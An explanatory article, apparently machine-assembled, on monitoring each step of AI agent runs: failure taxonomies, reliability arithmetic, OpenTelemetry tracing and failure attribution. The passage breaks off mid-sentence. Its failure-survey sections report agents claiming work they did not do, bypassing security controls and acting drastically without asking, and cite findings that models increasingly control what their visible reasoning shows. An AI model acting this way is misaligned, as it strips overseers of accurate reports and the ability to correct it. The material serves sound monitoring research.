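# Monitoring every step of an AI agent's run, and retry, fallback and human escalation when it fails

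## Agent runs, steps and the ways they fail

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool such as a database search or a web browser, and reading the result. People give agents tasks that take many actions, such as repairing software, filling in web forms or answering customers' requests. Each action builds on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the agent may still report success. Many builders therefore monitor each step as the agent runs. They also decide in advance how to respond when a check finds a problem. The agent may try again, software may undo what it did, a simpler method may replace the agent, or a person may take over.

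### The agent loop

An agent consists of a large language model (LLM) and a harness, which is the ordinary computer code around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums this up as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The model only produces text, so it cannot query a database or send an email on its own. To use a tool, it writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The harness reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

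A *step* is one turn of this loop (the model's output, the action and its result). A *run* is all the steps an agent takes on one task, and a *trace* is the time-ordered record of those steps. Runs vary greatly in length. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answering a question about which files are in a folder might take one or two turns, while restructuring a program's login code and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

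Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop down formally. Let g be the goal and o₀ what the agent observes at the start. At step i, let rᵢ be the model's recorded reasoning, aᵢ its action and oᵢ the observation that follows. After t steps the trace is

τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π, which depends on the goal and on the whole trace so far:

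aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ)

Because the agent samples each action from a distribution, two runs on the same request can take different routes. Each action also depends on the whole trace so far, which matters more for how runs fail. GitHub says that every call its Copilot agent makes to the model includes all earlier tool calls and their results. A wrong entry therefore remains in the input to every later choice, which is how early mistakes compound.

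In Anthropic's version of the agent loop, the harness continues as long as the model's latest output contains a tool call. It stops when there is no tool call, usually because the model has written a final answer, though a length limit or a refusal also ends the loop. This stopping rule does not include a check that the agent achieved its goal.

### A refund in twelve steps

Researchers often test agents on customer service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the typical failures in customer service as wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on $80 headphones, and the shop's agent handles the request as follows.

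| Step | What the agent does | Effect outside the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's account from her email address | None |
| 2 | Lists her orders | None |
| 3 | Opens the order and reads the price and payment method | None |
| 4 | Looks up the delivery date | None |
| 5 | Searches for the refund policy | None |
| 6 | Reads the policy for this kind of product | None |
| 7 | Calculates the amount due | None |
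| 8 | Issues the refund through the payment service | Money leaves the shop |
| 9 | Marks the order as refunded | The order record changes |
| 10 | Adds a note to the customer's account | The account record changes |
| 11 | Emails the customer | She reads the message |
| 12 | Reports that the case is closed, without a tool call | The run ends |

If the payment service doesn't answer in time at step 8, the harness stops waiting and returns a timeout message to the model. The timeout is easy to detect, but it doesn't show whether the refund went through, because the network may have lost either the request or only the confirmation. An agent that resends the request may pay the customer twice.

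The model may also get the format of a tool call wrong, for example by leaving out the order number. A harness can return an error message, which gives the model a chance to correct the call, but some malformed calls produce no message. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, includes a refund conversation in which the harness ran a tool only if the model wrote a bracketed marker on its own line. Muse Glimmer 30B announced a look-up or a check in seven consecutive replies but never wrote the marker, so no tool ran, and the simulated customer eventually complained about the lack of progress. The same model made no tool call in 660 of its 1,452 customer-service conversations, whereas Qwen 3.8 27B made at least one in every conversation.

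A misread policy is harder to catch. Say the headphones arrived 45 days ago and the shop accepts returns for 30 days, but at step 6 the agent applies a 60-day limit meant for another kind of product. If the payment service checks only the payment, it will still issue the refund. The refund tool in the test environment of *trajectory-judge* (2026), for example, checks that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. It does not check whether the customer is entitled to a refund.

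An agent can make this kind of mistake even when it already has the relevant facts. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a benchmark case in which a customer had paid for a $989.70 tablet with a gift card and wanted the refund on a credit card. The policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's profile. The agent had just read the order, including the payment method, but still offered to send the refund to the credit card.

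The fourth problem is a loop. At step 5 the search for the policy returns nothing, so the agent rewords the search, gets nothing again and keeps rewording. Every call is valid and every result arrives promptly, so checking each step separately may not reveal the problem.

### Errors, failures and silent failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service, and an *error* as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. For an agent, an error is a wrong state inside the run, and a failure is a run that does not deliver what the user asked for. The 60-day limit that the agent has wrongly adopted after step 6 is an error. It leads to a failure when the agent acts on it and sends the money.

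Many errors never lead to a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, redundancy in the system may stop an error, or the system may never use the faulty part of its state. If the agent misreads the customer's postcode at step 1 and no later step needs it, the refund is unaffected. Agents also correct some of their own errors. Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents operating desktop and web applications, and the agents resolved 725 of the errors without help. In one trace, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, recognised the problem at the next step, and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

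A *silent failure* is a run that misses its goal without a crash, an error code or any other outward sign. Avižienis and colleagues use the term in an older sense, for a system that delivers nothing, and call a failure without a warning an "unsignaled failure". The misread refund policy produces a silent failure in the newer sense. All twelve steps return success, and the customer has little reason to complain about a refund the shop did not owe her.

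### The commonest kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in systems where several agents share a task. Six expert annotators helped analyze traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks across more than 200 tasks. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Agreement between annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tasks came from benchmarks and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe older models under test conditions.

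*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classifies the agent failures that users reported on Reddit. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a first list of failure types by hand from 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed, and ended with 23. A classifier built on the same model went through the whole collection and found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. On a sample of 95 posts that two of the researchers had labelled, its precision averaged 0.95 and its recall 0.66, meaning that its labels were nearly always right but it missed about a third of the failures.

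| Rank | Cemri and colleagues: failures in benchmark traces | Share | Mittal and colleagues: failures in Reddit posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeating steps | 15.7% | Running on without progress | 15.4% |
| 2 | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% | Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| 3 | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Departing from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
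| 4 | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Reporting actions it did not take | 10.3% |
| 5 | Approving a wrong result | 9.1% | Using far more resources than the task needs | 9.1% |

Getting stuck ranks first in both lists. One Reddit user described an agent that "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times". Ignoring instructions also ranks high in both. MAST comes from multi-agent systems, but much of it applies to a single agent. The two failure modes that clearly require a second agent, withholding information from it and ignoring its input, together account for less than 3% of the failures.

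The fourth type on the Reddit list is the closest to a silent failure, because the agent's own report hides the problem. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting the change. The fifth MAST mode, approving a wrong result, has a similar effect and may matter more than its share suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models and reports that this mode separated failed from successful runs better than any other. With Gemini-3-Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so for that model, at least, finding this mode in a trace is weak evidence that the run failed.

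The shares in the table come from Reddit reports and are not failure rates. Mittal and colleagues deliberately left out service outages, slow responses and tasks beyond the model's ability, so their list doesn't cover a timeout like the one at step 8. Users can also report only the failures they notice. To better gauge how common each type is, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read descriptions and examples of five types and said whether they had encountered them. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the one from Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). Giving in to the user against the evidence ranked first, reported by 15 of 17 respondents, while 11 of 17 had seen an agent run on without progress and 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. These proportions are rough because so few people judged each type.

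The same survey suggests why complaints are a poor guide to silent failures. Before seeing any examples, only 36 of the 73 respondents could describe a specific failure from their own experience. Respondents also expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability). These included bypassing security controls, taking drastic actions without asking, and misreporting completed work. These are impressions, partly from people who had never encountered the failure in question, but they fit the refund example, where the costly mistake raises no alarm.

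The mix of complaints also changed over the 18 months of posts. The share about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents running too long, wasting resources or stopping too early rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them larger tasks, which leave more room for waste.

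### Possible responses

A *monitor* is a program or model that reads the steps and flags errors or likely failure. When it raises a flag, the system has five broad options. It can let the agent continue and either correct the error or finish despite it. It can retry the failed step, perhaps after a pause or with an error message added to the model's input. It can undo earlier steps, returning the run and, where possible, the outside world to an earlier state. It can fall back on a simpler or different method, such as a fixed refund form in place of the agent. Or it can hand the decision or the whole run to a person.

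Most of these responses come from distributed computing, where programs on separate machines have to handle lost messages and crashes, and from control engineering, where a simple backup controller can take over from a complex one. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues already includes rollback to an earlier state, degraded modes with reduced service, and recovery with an operator's help. In their scheme, a rollback begins only after the system has detected an error. A timer can detect a missing reply from the payment service, but a monitor has to compare the agent's decision with the refund policy to detect that the agent misread it.

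## Why monitoring every step is put first

Checking each step of a refund agent's run as it happens gives a shop a chance to catch a misread policy at step 6, two steps before any money moves. If the shop checked only once, after step 12, the payment would already have gone out and the customer would have read the email. Another reason to check each step is that a small chance of error at each one adds up over a long run. Several organisations recommend step monitoring for reasons like these, although none ranks it above every other part of an agent's design.

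### Who recommends it

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report from Partnership on AI, makes the most direct case for monitoring agents during a run. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, and the report's 13 authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub. The report defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls in a person.

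In their framework, the amount of detection an agent needs depends on how serious the consequences of a failure could be (stakes), how easily someone can correct or undo an action (reversibility), and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions (affordances). The framework counts financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible, so the payment at step 8 and the email at step 11 of the refund run need closer scrutiny than the other steps. A check just before step 8 would cover much of the risk if it also examined how the agent had reached its decision.

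The authors recommend several layers of checks, because no single one catches every problem. They warn that monitoring can cost about as much as the agent itself, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with flags or miss critical failures. Although the title includes the word "prioritizing", they do not rank detection against other design choices, such as a shorter workflow or a stronger model, in their summary.

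Srikumar, the report's first author, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that restrictions on an agent assume the builder can predict its failures, whereas monitoring is meant for failures nobody predicted. But monitors have a similar weakness. A monitor that compares each refund with the returns policy catches the 60-day mistake only because somebody thought to give it the policy.

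McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* gives the advice most plainly: "Make it easy to track and verify every step". McKinsey, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, based its advice on more than 50 agent projects that it led and dozens of others. Verifying every step is the fourth of its six lessons, and redesigning the workflow is the first. In the main example, a company that resolves legal disputes saw the accuracy of its document-review system drop suddenly on a new set of cases. Because the team had recorded every step, it soon found that some groups of users were submitting poor-quality data. The example shows that step records help people diagnose a problem afterwards, but not that live monitoring prevents failures. McKinsey gives no figures for the accuracy before or after.

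*Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives related advice for stages rather than single steps. It recommends dividing a workflow into stages, saving the output of each stage, and validating it before the next one starts. This validation appears at the third of five levels of maturity, alongside standard rules for retries and a full trace of the run. A practitioners' post from August 2026, published by CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, instead puts hard limits first, namely a maximum number of turns, a budget of calls for each tool, and a block on identical consecutive calls. It says "Alerts are the second line of defense, not the first," because a tight loop can use up a budget before anyone reads the alert. In the refund example, the agent keeps rewording its policy search, so a block on identical calls would not stop it, but a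 limit on turns would.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that one wrong step spoils the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

pⁿ

If p is 0.98, the twelve-step refund succeeds 78% of the time, and a 50-step run succeeds only 36% of the time.

Now add a monitor that catches a share c of the errors, and suppose that the system repairs a share r of the errors it catches. A step goes wrong with probability 1 − p, and the system then puts it right with probability cr. The reliability of a step therefore rises to

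p′ = p + (1 − p)cr

With c = 0.7 and r = 0.6, the system fixes 42% of all errors. This raises step reliability from 0.98 to 0.9884, a small increase that makes a large difference to long runs.

| Steps in the run | Success without monitoring | Success with monitoring and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 94% |
| 12 | 78% | 87% |
| 50 | 36% | 56% |
| 100 | 13% | 31% |

Detection alone does not raise these success rates. If r is zero, p′ equals p, however many errors the monitor catches. Stopping a bad run may still prevent harm, such as a payment the shop did not owe, but it does not complete the user's task.

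Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the first formula to find the run length H at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 34 steps without the monitor and 59 with it. Higher success rates are much harder to reach. To succeed in 90% of 50-step runs, the agent needs a step reliability of about 0.998. If the agent starts at 0.98, the system would have to catch and repair about 89% of its errors.

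These results rest on strong assumptions: errors are independent and equally likely at every step, no error is harmless, the agent never corrects an error by itself, the monitor raises no false alarms, and repairs never introduce new mistakes.

The assumption about self-correction is too pessimistic, since the agents that Duan and colleagues studied resolved about half of their own errors. If the agent in the 50-step example also corrects half of its errors, the run succeeds 61% of the time without a monitor. A monitor that fixes 42% of the remaining errors raises the figure to 75%, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of 19. False alarms reduce the gain further, because interrupting a run that is going well can make it fail.

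### Whether the error rate stays constant

Most of the evidence on the assumption of equal risk comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant *hazard rate*, meaning a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time, given that they have not failed already. Success then declines like radioactive decay. If T₅₀ is the time horizon, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

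S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This is the continuous version of pⁿ. It measures task length in human time, so the result doesn't depend on whether an hour's work counts as one step or sixty. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The half-life model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. Tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For 99% reliability they should be about 1/70 as long, and for 99.9% about 1/700. METR's early results came close to the 80% prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where the model predicts 19. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must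 all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. Humans did better than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length.

In February 2026, however, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

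S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the timescale and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve reduces to the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its time horizon, instead of the 25% the half-life model predicts. It succeeds on 84% of tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, instead of 93%.

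A falling hazard would be a reason to concentrate monitoring on the early steps. But Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this kind of data cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the hard tasks account for most of the early failures. The average hazard then falls along the combined curve, even though the hazard within each task stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task.

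To observe individual steps, Zhao gave models chains of small calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, so a program could check every answer. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments showed the same effect. In one of them, gpt-oss-20b's success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b.

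Errors also became more frequent in the second half of the long tasks. In the first experiment, the share of 48-step runs that were correct to the end was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if each run's error rate had stayed constant. The models were small and wrote one long answer without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, a builder who measures p on short runs and extrapolates with pⁿ could badly overestimate the success rate on long ones.

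### How earlier errors cause new ones

One reason for a rising error rate is that a model can become less accurate after reading its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the 15th turn even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not happen until the 69th turn.

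The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect history, so the decline was partly due to the length of the input. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from the model's training to continue a text in the most likely way.

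For a model with this tendency, catching an early error helps more than the formula for p′ implies, because the repair also prevents some later errors. The repair may have to remove the mistake from the model's input rather than just add a correction after it. In the experiments, deleting earlier turns from the input reduced self-conditioning.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since most leading models now reason this way, self-conditioning is a weaker argument for step monitoring than it was for older models. But early errors still spread in the other way. A thinking model that starts a turn with the wrong total and adds the next number correctly still ends with the wrong total, just as the refund agent can carry out every later step correctly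 after misreading the policy.

### Shorter runs, final checks and better models

The arithmetic that supports monitoring supports two alternatives equally well. In the 50-step example, a builder can reach 56% success by fixing 42% of the errors through monitoring, by using a model that makes 42% fewer errors, or by cutting the run from 50 steps to 29. The choice depends on which option is cheapest and most practical, and the formula doesn't include cost or practicality.

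*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that many builders chose short runs in 2025. Between April and November of that year, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with an answer on run length, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than 5. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a run of ten steps succeeds 82% of the time.

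Builders also restricted what their agents could do. In 16 of the 20 case studies, they had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order. Another agent investigates software incidents with read-only access and writes reports for engineers, so its mistakes cannot directly damage the live system. Simpler automation may do better on routine work. McKinsey advises that fixed rules or a single prompt to a language model can be more reliable than an agent "out of the box".

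People did much of the checking in these systems. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human evaluation, 52% used a language model to judge the output, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined several methods. A ten-step limit is thus partly a form of monitoring, because a person looks at the work every few steps. Pan and colleagues describe what builders did, but they did not test whether shorter runs made the systems more reliable. Their survey drew heavily on their professional networks, and they warn against treating its percentages as fixed. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so builders may now allow longer runs.

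Another alternative is to check only the final result. In the 50-step example, if a final check catches 70% of failed runs and the system restarts those from the beginning, allowing one restart raises the success rate from 36% to 53%. Allowing two raises it to 60%, slightly more than step monitoring achieved, and increases the average run from 50 steps to about 82, but the system needs no monitor during the run.

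This result depends on two conditions that many agents do not meet. First, the restarted run must fail independently of the first one, but an agent that misreads the refund policy once may well misread it again. Second, the failed run must have no lasting effects. A coding agent in an isolated test environment comes close to meeting this condition, because the builder can test the finished program and discard a bad one. The refund agent has already sent the money by the time a final check finds the mistake, so a restart could pay the customer twice. The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that good final checks are also uncommon outside coding. The team with the insurance agent, for instance, learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals.

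Better models are the strongest alternative to monitoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November 2026. On METR's largely software-based tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Under the half-life model, halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so a system that fixes 42% of errors lengthens it by a factor of about 1.7. At the current rate, model progress produces the same gain in just under three months.

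Monitoring can still help despite that comparison, since a builder can monitor a better model too. Users may also assign longer tasks to better models, as Mittal and colleagues suspect they already do. If the error rate per step halves and the number of steps doubles, the success rate stays about the same.

A 27-hour horizon is also a poor guide to the reliability that a business needs. Under the half-life model, a model with that horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the figure is about 84 seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because curves that agree near 50% diverge widely at high reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the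 result.

METR's time horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Agents also struggle with work that has no checkable answers. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Naam compares estimates based on METR's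 benchmark with data OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A builder who relied on the benchmark alone could therefore greatly overestimate how long an agent can work unsupervised.

None of these works compares the design choices directly. A fair test would give the same tasks and budget to a monitored agent, an agent with only a final check, a shorter fixed workflow and an unmonitored agent with a stronger model. It would count completed tasks, lasting damage and hours of human attention. The closest to this is the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which tested several remedies for self-conditioning. Switching to a thinking model removed the effect, but prompting a model to verify its own answers, a simple form of step monitoring, did not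 fully remove it.

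## Recording each step and finding where a run went wrong

An engineer investigating a failed run and a monitor can both check only what the system records. They can find the refund agent's mistake at step 6 if the trace includes the policy text and the agent's reading of it. With only timings and error codes, the run would appear normal.

### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

A trace consists of *spans*. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled values called attributes. It also includes its own identifier, the trace's identifier and the identifier of its *parent*, the span that started it. A viewer uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, with the whole run at the root and the model and tool calls below it. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second agent's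 calls form their own branch.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that develops common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes the names of spans, the parts that make up an agent's trace. The span for a whole run is named `invoke_agent` followed by the agent's name, the span for a model call is named `chat` followed by the model's name, and the span for a tool call is named `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name. The conventions also classify attributes by how necessary they are.

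| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; company that provides the model |
| Required where it applies | Type of error, such as a timeout; agent's name; conversation identifier |
| Recommended | Number of tokens in and out; reason the model stopped; exact model that replied |
| Opt-in | System instructions; text of the messages |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Providers charge by the token, so a builder can calculate each span's cost by multiplying its token counts by the provider's prices.

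If the payment service timed out at step 8, the error attribute would appear on the span for that tool call. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises builders to also copy a tool's error status to the parent span, which makes the problem easier to spot from the top of the tree. But an agent may recover from a failed call, so an error on a parent span doesn't prove the run failed.

The conventions are unfinished and still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model's provider and version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. Software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format unless the builder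 chooses the new one, so a company that combines traces from several frameworks may find the same information under two names.

### A trace in which every call succeeds

The table shows the refund run from the policy search to the payment, with illustrative times and wording. Span A is the parent of all the others. The last column shows the text of messages, tool arguments and results, which the builder has opted in to recording.

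| Span | Time | Tokens in / out | Error | Recorded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. `invoke_agent refund_agent` | 0.0–28.0 s | | None | Customer wants a refund on headphones |
| B. `chat`, step 5 | 9.8–11.4 s | 4,000 / 40 | None | Requests a search for the refund policy |
| C. `execute_tool search_policy` | 11.4–11.7 s | | None | "Headphones: 30 days from delivery. Speakers: 60 days." |
| D. `chat`, step 6 | 11.7–13.8 s | 4,500 / 70 | None | "The limit is 60 days." Requests a check with days = 45, limit = 60 |
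| E. `execute_tool check_window` | 13.8–13.9 s | | None | "Within the limit" |
| F. `chat`, step 7 | 13.9–15.4 s | 5,000 / 40 | None | Requests the amount due |
| G. `execute_tool calculate_refund` | 15.4–15.5 s | | None | "$80.00" |
| H. `chat`, step 8 | 15.5–16.9 s | 5,500 / 50 | None | Requests a refund of $80.00 |
| I. `execute_tool issue_refund` | 16.9–17.7 s | | None | "Refund complete" |

No span contains an error and no call is unusually slow. Without the last column, an engineer would see the agent look up a policy, check a time limit and pay $80, as it would in a correct run. Even with the text, span D looks reasonable until the engineer compares it with the search result in span C. The tool in span E then works correctly but uses the wrong limit.

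Span D contains a written statement of the mistake, but builders can't count on models to write one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. It also concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models. Tool arguments and results are firmer evidence of what an agent did. In this run, "limit = 60" would reveal the mistake even if the model had written nothing about the policy.

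### Storage, sampling and private data

Full traces grow quickly because each model call includes the earlier steps. Suppose the instructions take s tokens and each step adds m more. The input to call t is then s + (t − 1)m tokens, and the inputs to all n calls add up to

ns + mn(n − 1)/2

With s = 2,000 and m = 500, as in the table, a 12-step run has 57,000 input tokens and a 100-step run has about 2.7 million. At four bytes per token, the longer run takes up nearly 11 megabytes. Storing each piece of text only once would take about 0.2 megabytes, but the viewer would then have to reassemble what the model saw at each call. OpenTelemetry once recorded each message as a separate event, but according to Greptime, it changed the design because long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search.

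Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of traces. The simplest method is to choose which to keep when each run starts, before anyone knows how it will end. Another is to wait until the run has finished and keep the traces with errors or long delays, but this would discard the refund run above. Random sampling also misses rare failures. If an agent misreads the policy in five runs a day and the shop keeps a random 10% of traces, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of keeping at least one of the five. The shop could instead keep every run that moved money and a random sample of the rest.

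The text that reveals a mistake often contains private data, such as the customer's email address and order history, so the OpenTelemetry conventions make recording message text opt-in. OpenObserve, another monitoring company, points out that engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data in it, but usually have to read the prompt and the reply to fix a bad model response. A builder can mask names and addresses, restrict access to the text, or delete it sooner than the rest of the trace, although some laws require companies to keep logs for a minimum period. If the masking software also removes all dates, nobody can use the trace to check whether the headphones arrived 45 days ago.

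Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much missing text in a trace hinders finding the cause of a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded the inputs, outputs, tool logs and system configuration for each. A language model that could search the full trace found the step responsible for the failure in 30% of runs. It succeeded in 19% without the inputs, and in 17% without the inputs and configuration data. The paper's headline improvement of 76% is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. Accuracy in naming the responsible agent or component fell proportionally less when these details were missing, from 66% to 54%.

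### What counts as the decisive step

The search for the step that caused a failure is called *failure attribution*. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a common definition based on a thought experiment. Take a failed run, leave everything before step t unchanged, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the agent continue. The decisive step is the earliest one at which this repair works:

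t\* = min{ t : the run succeeds after a correction at step t }

In the refund run, this is step 6. With the correct limit of 30 days, the agent would decline the refund because the customer was too late. A single rerun is weak evidence because agents make random choices, so the new run may succeed or fail for unrelated reasons.

Other definitions give different answers for the same run. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a second agent had the job of checking the policy decision at step 7 and missed the error, Chen and colleagues would place the failure at step 7. Under a definition based only on changes to the shop's records, the failure would be at step 8, because the agent could still have declined until the payment.

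Human annotators also disagree about which step was decisive. In the same study, their initial agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found more than one annotated error in 81% of the 143 traces in TRAIL, a collection of real agent runs, with an average of four. Some answers marked wrong on attribution tests may therefore be reasonable alternatives.

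### Results on attribution benchmarks

The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. It was used to test three ways for an LLM judge to find the error: reading the whole trace at once, reading it step by step until an error appears, and repeatedly choosing which half of the trace contains the error. The highest accuracy any method reached was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. The traces contain only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs this is too little for a developer to identify the cause reliably.

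Later methods add information about how the steps depend on each other. One reason is what Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call "downstream contamination". A wrong tool argument may look plausible, while the error messages and failed retries that follow look much worse. A method that scores each step separately tends to blame a retry. Their method, SOAP, passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

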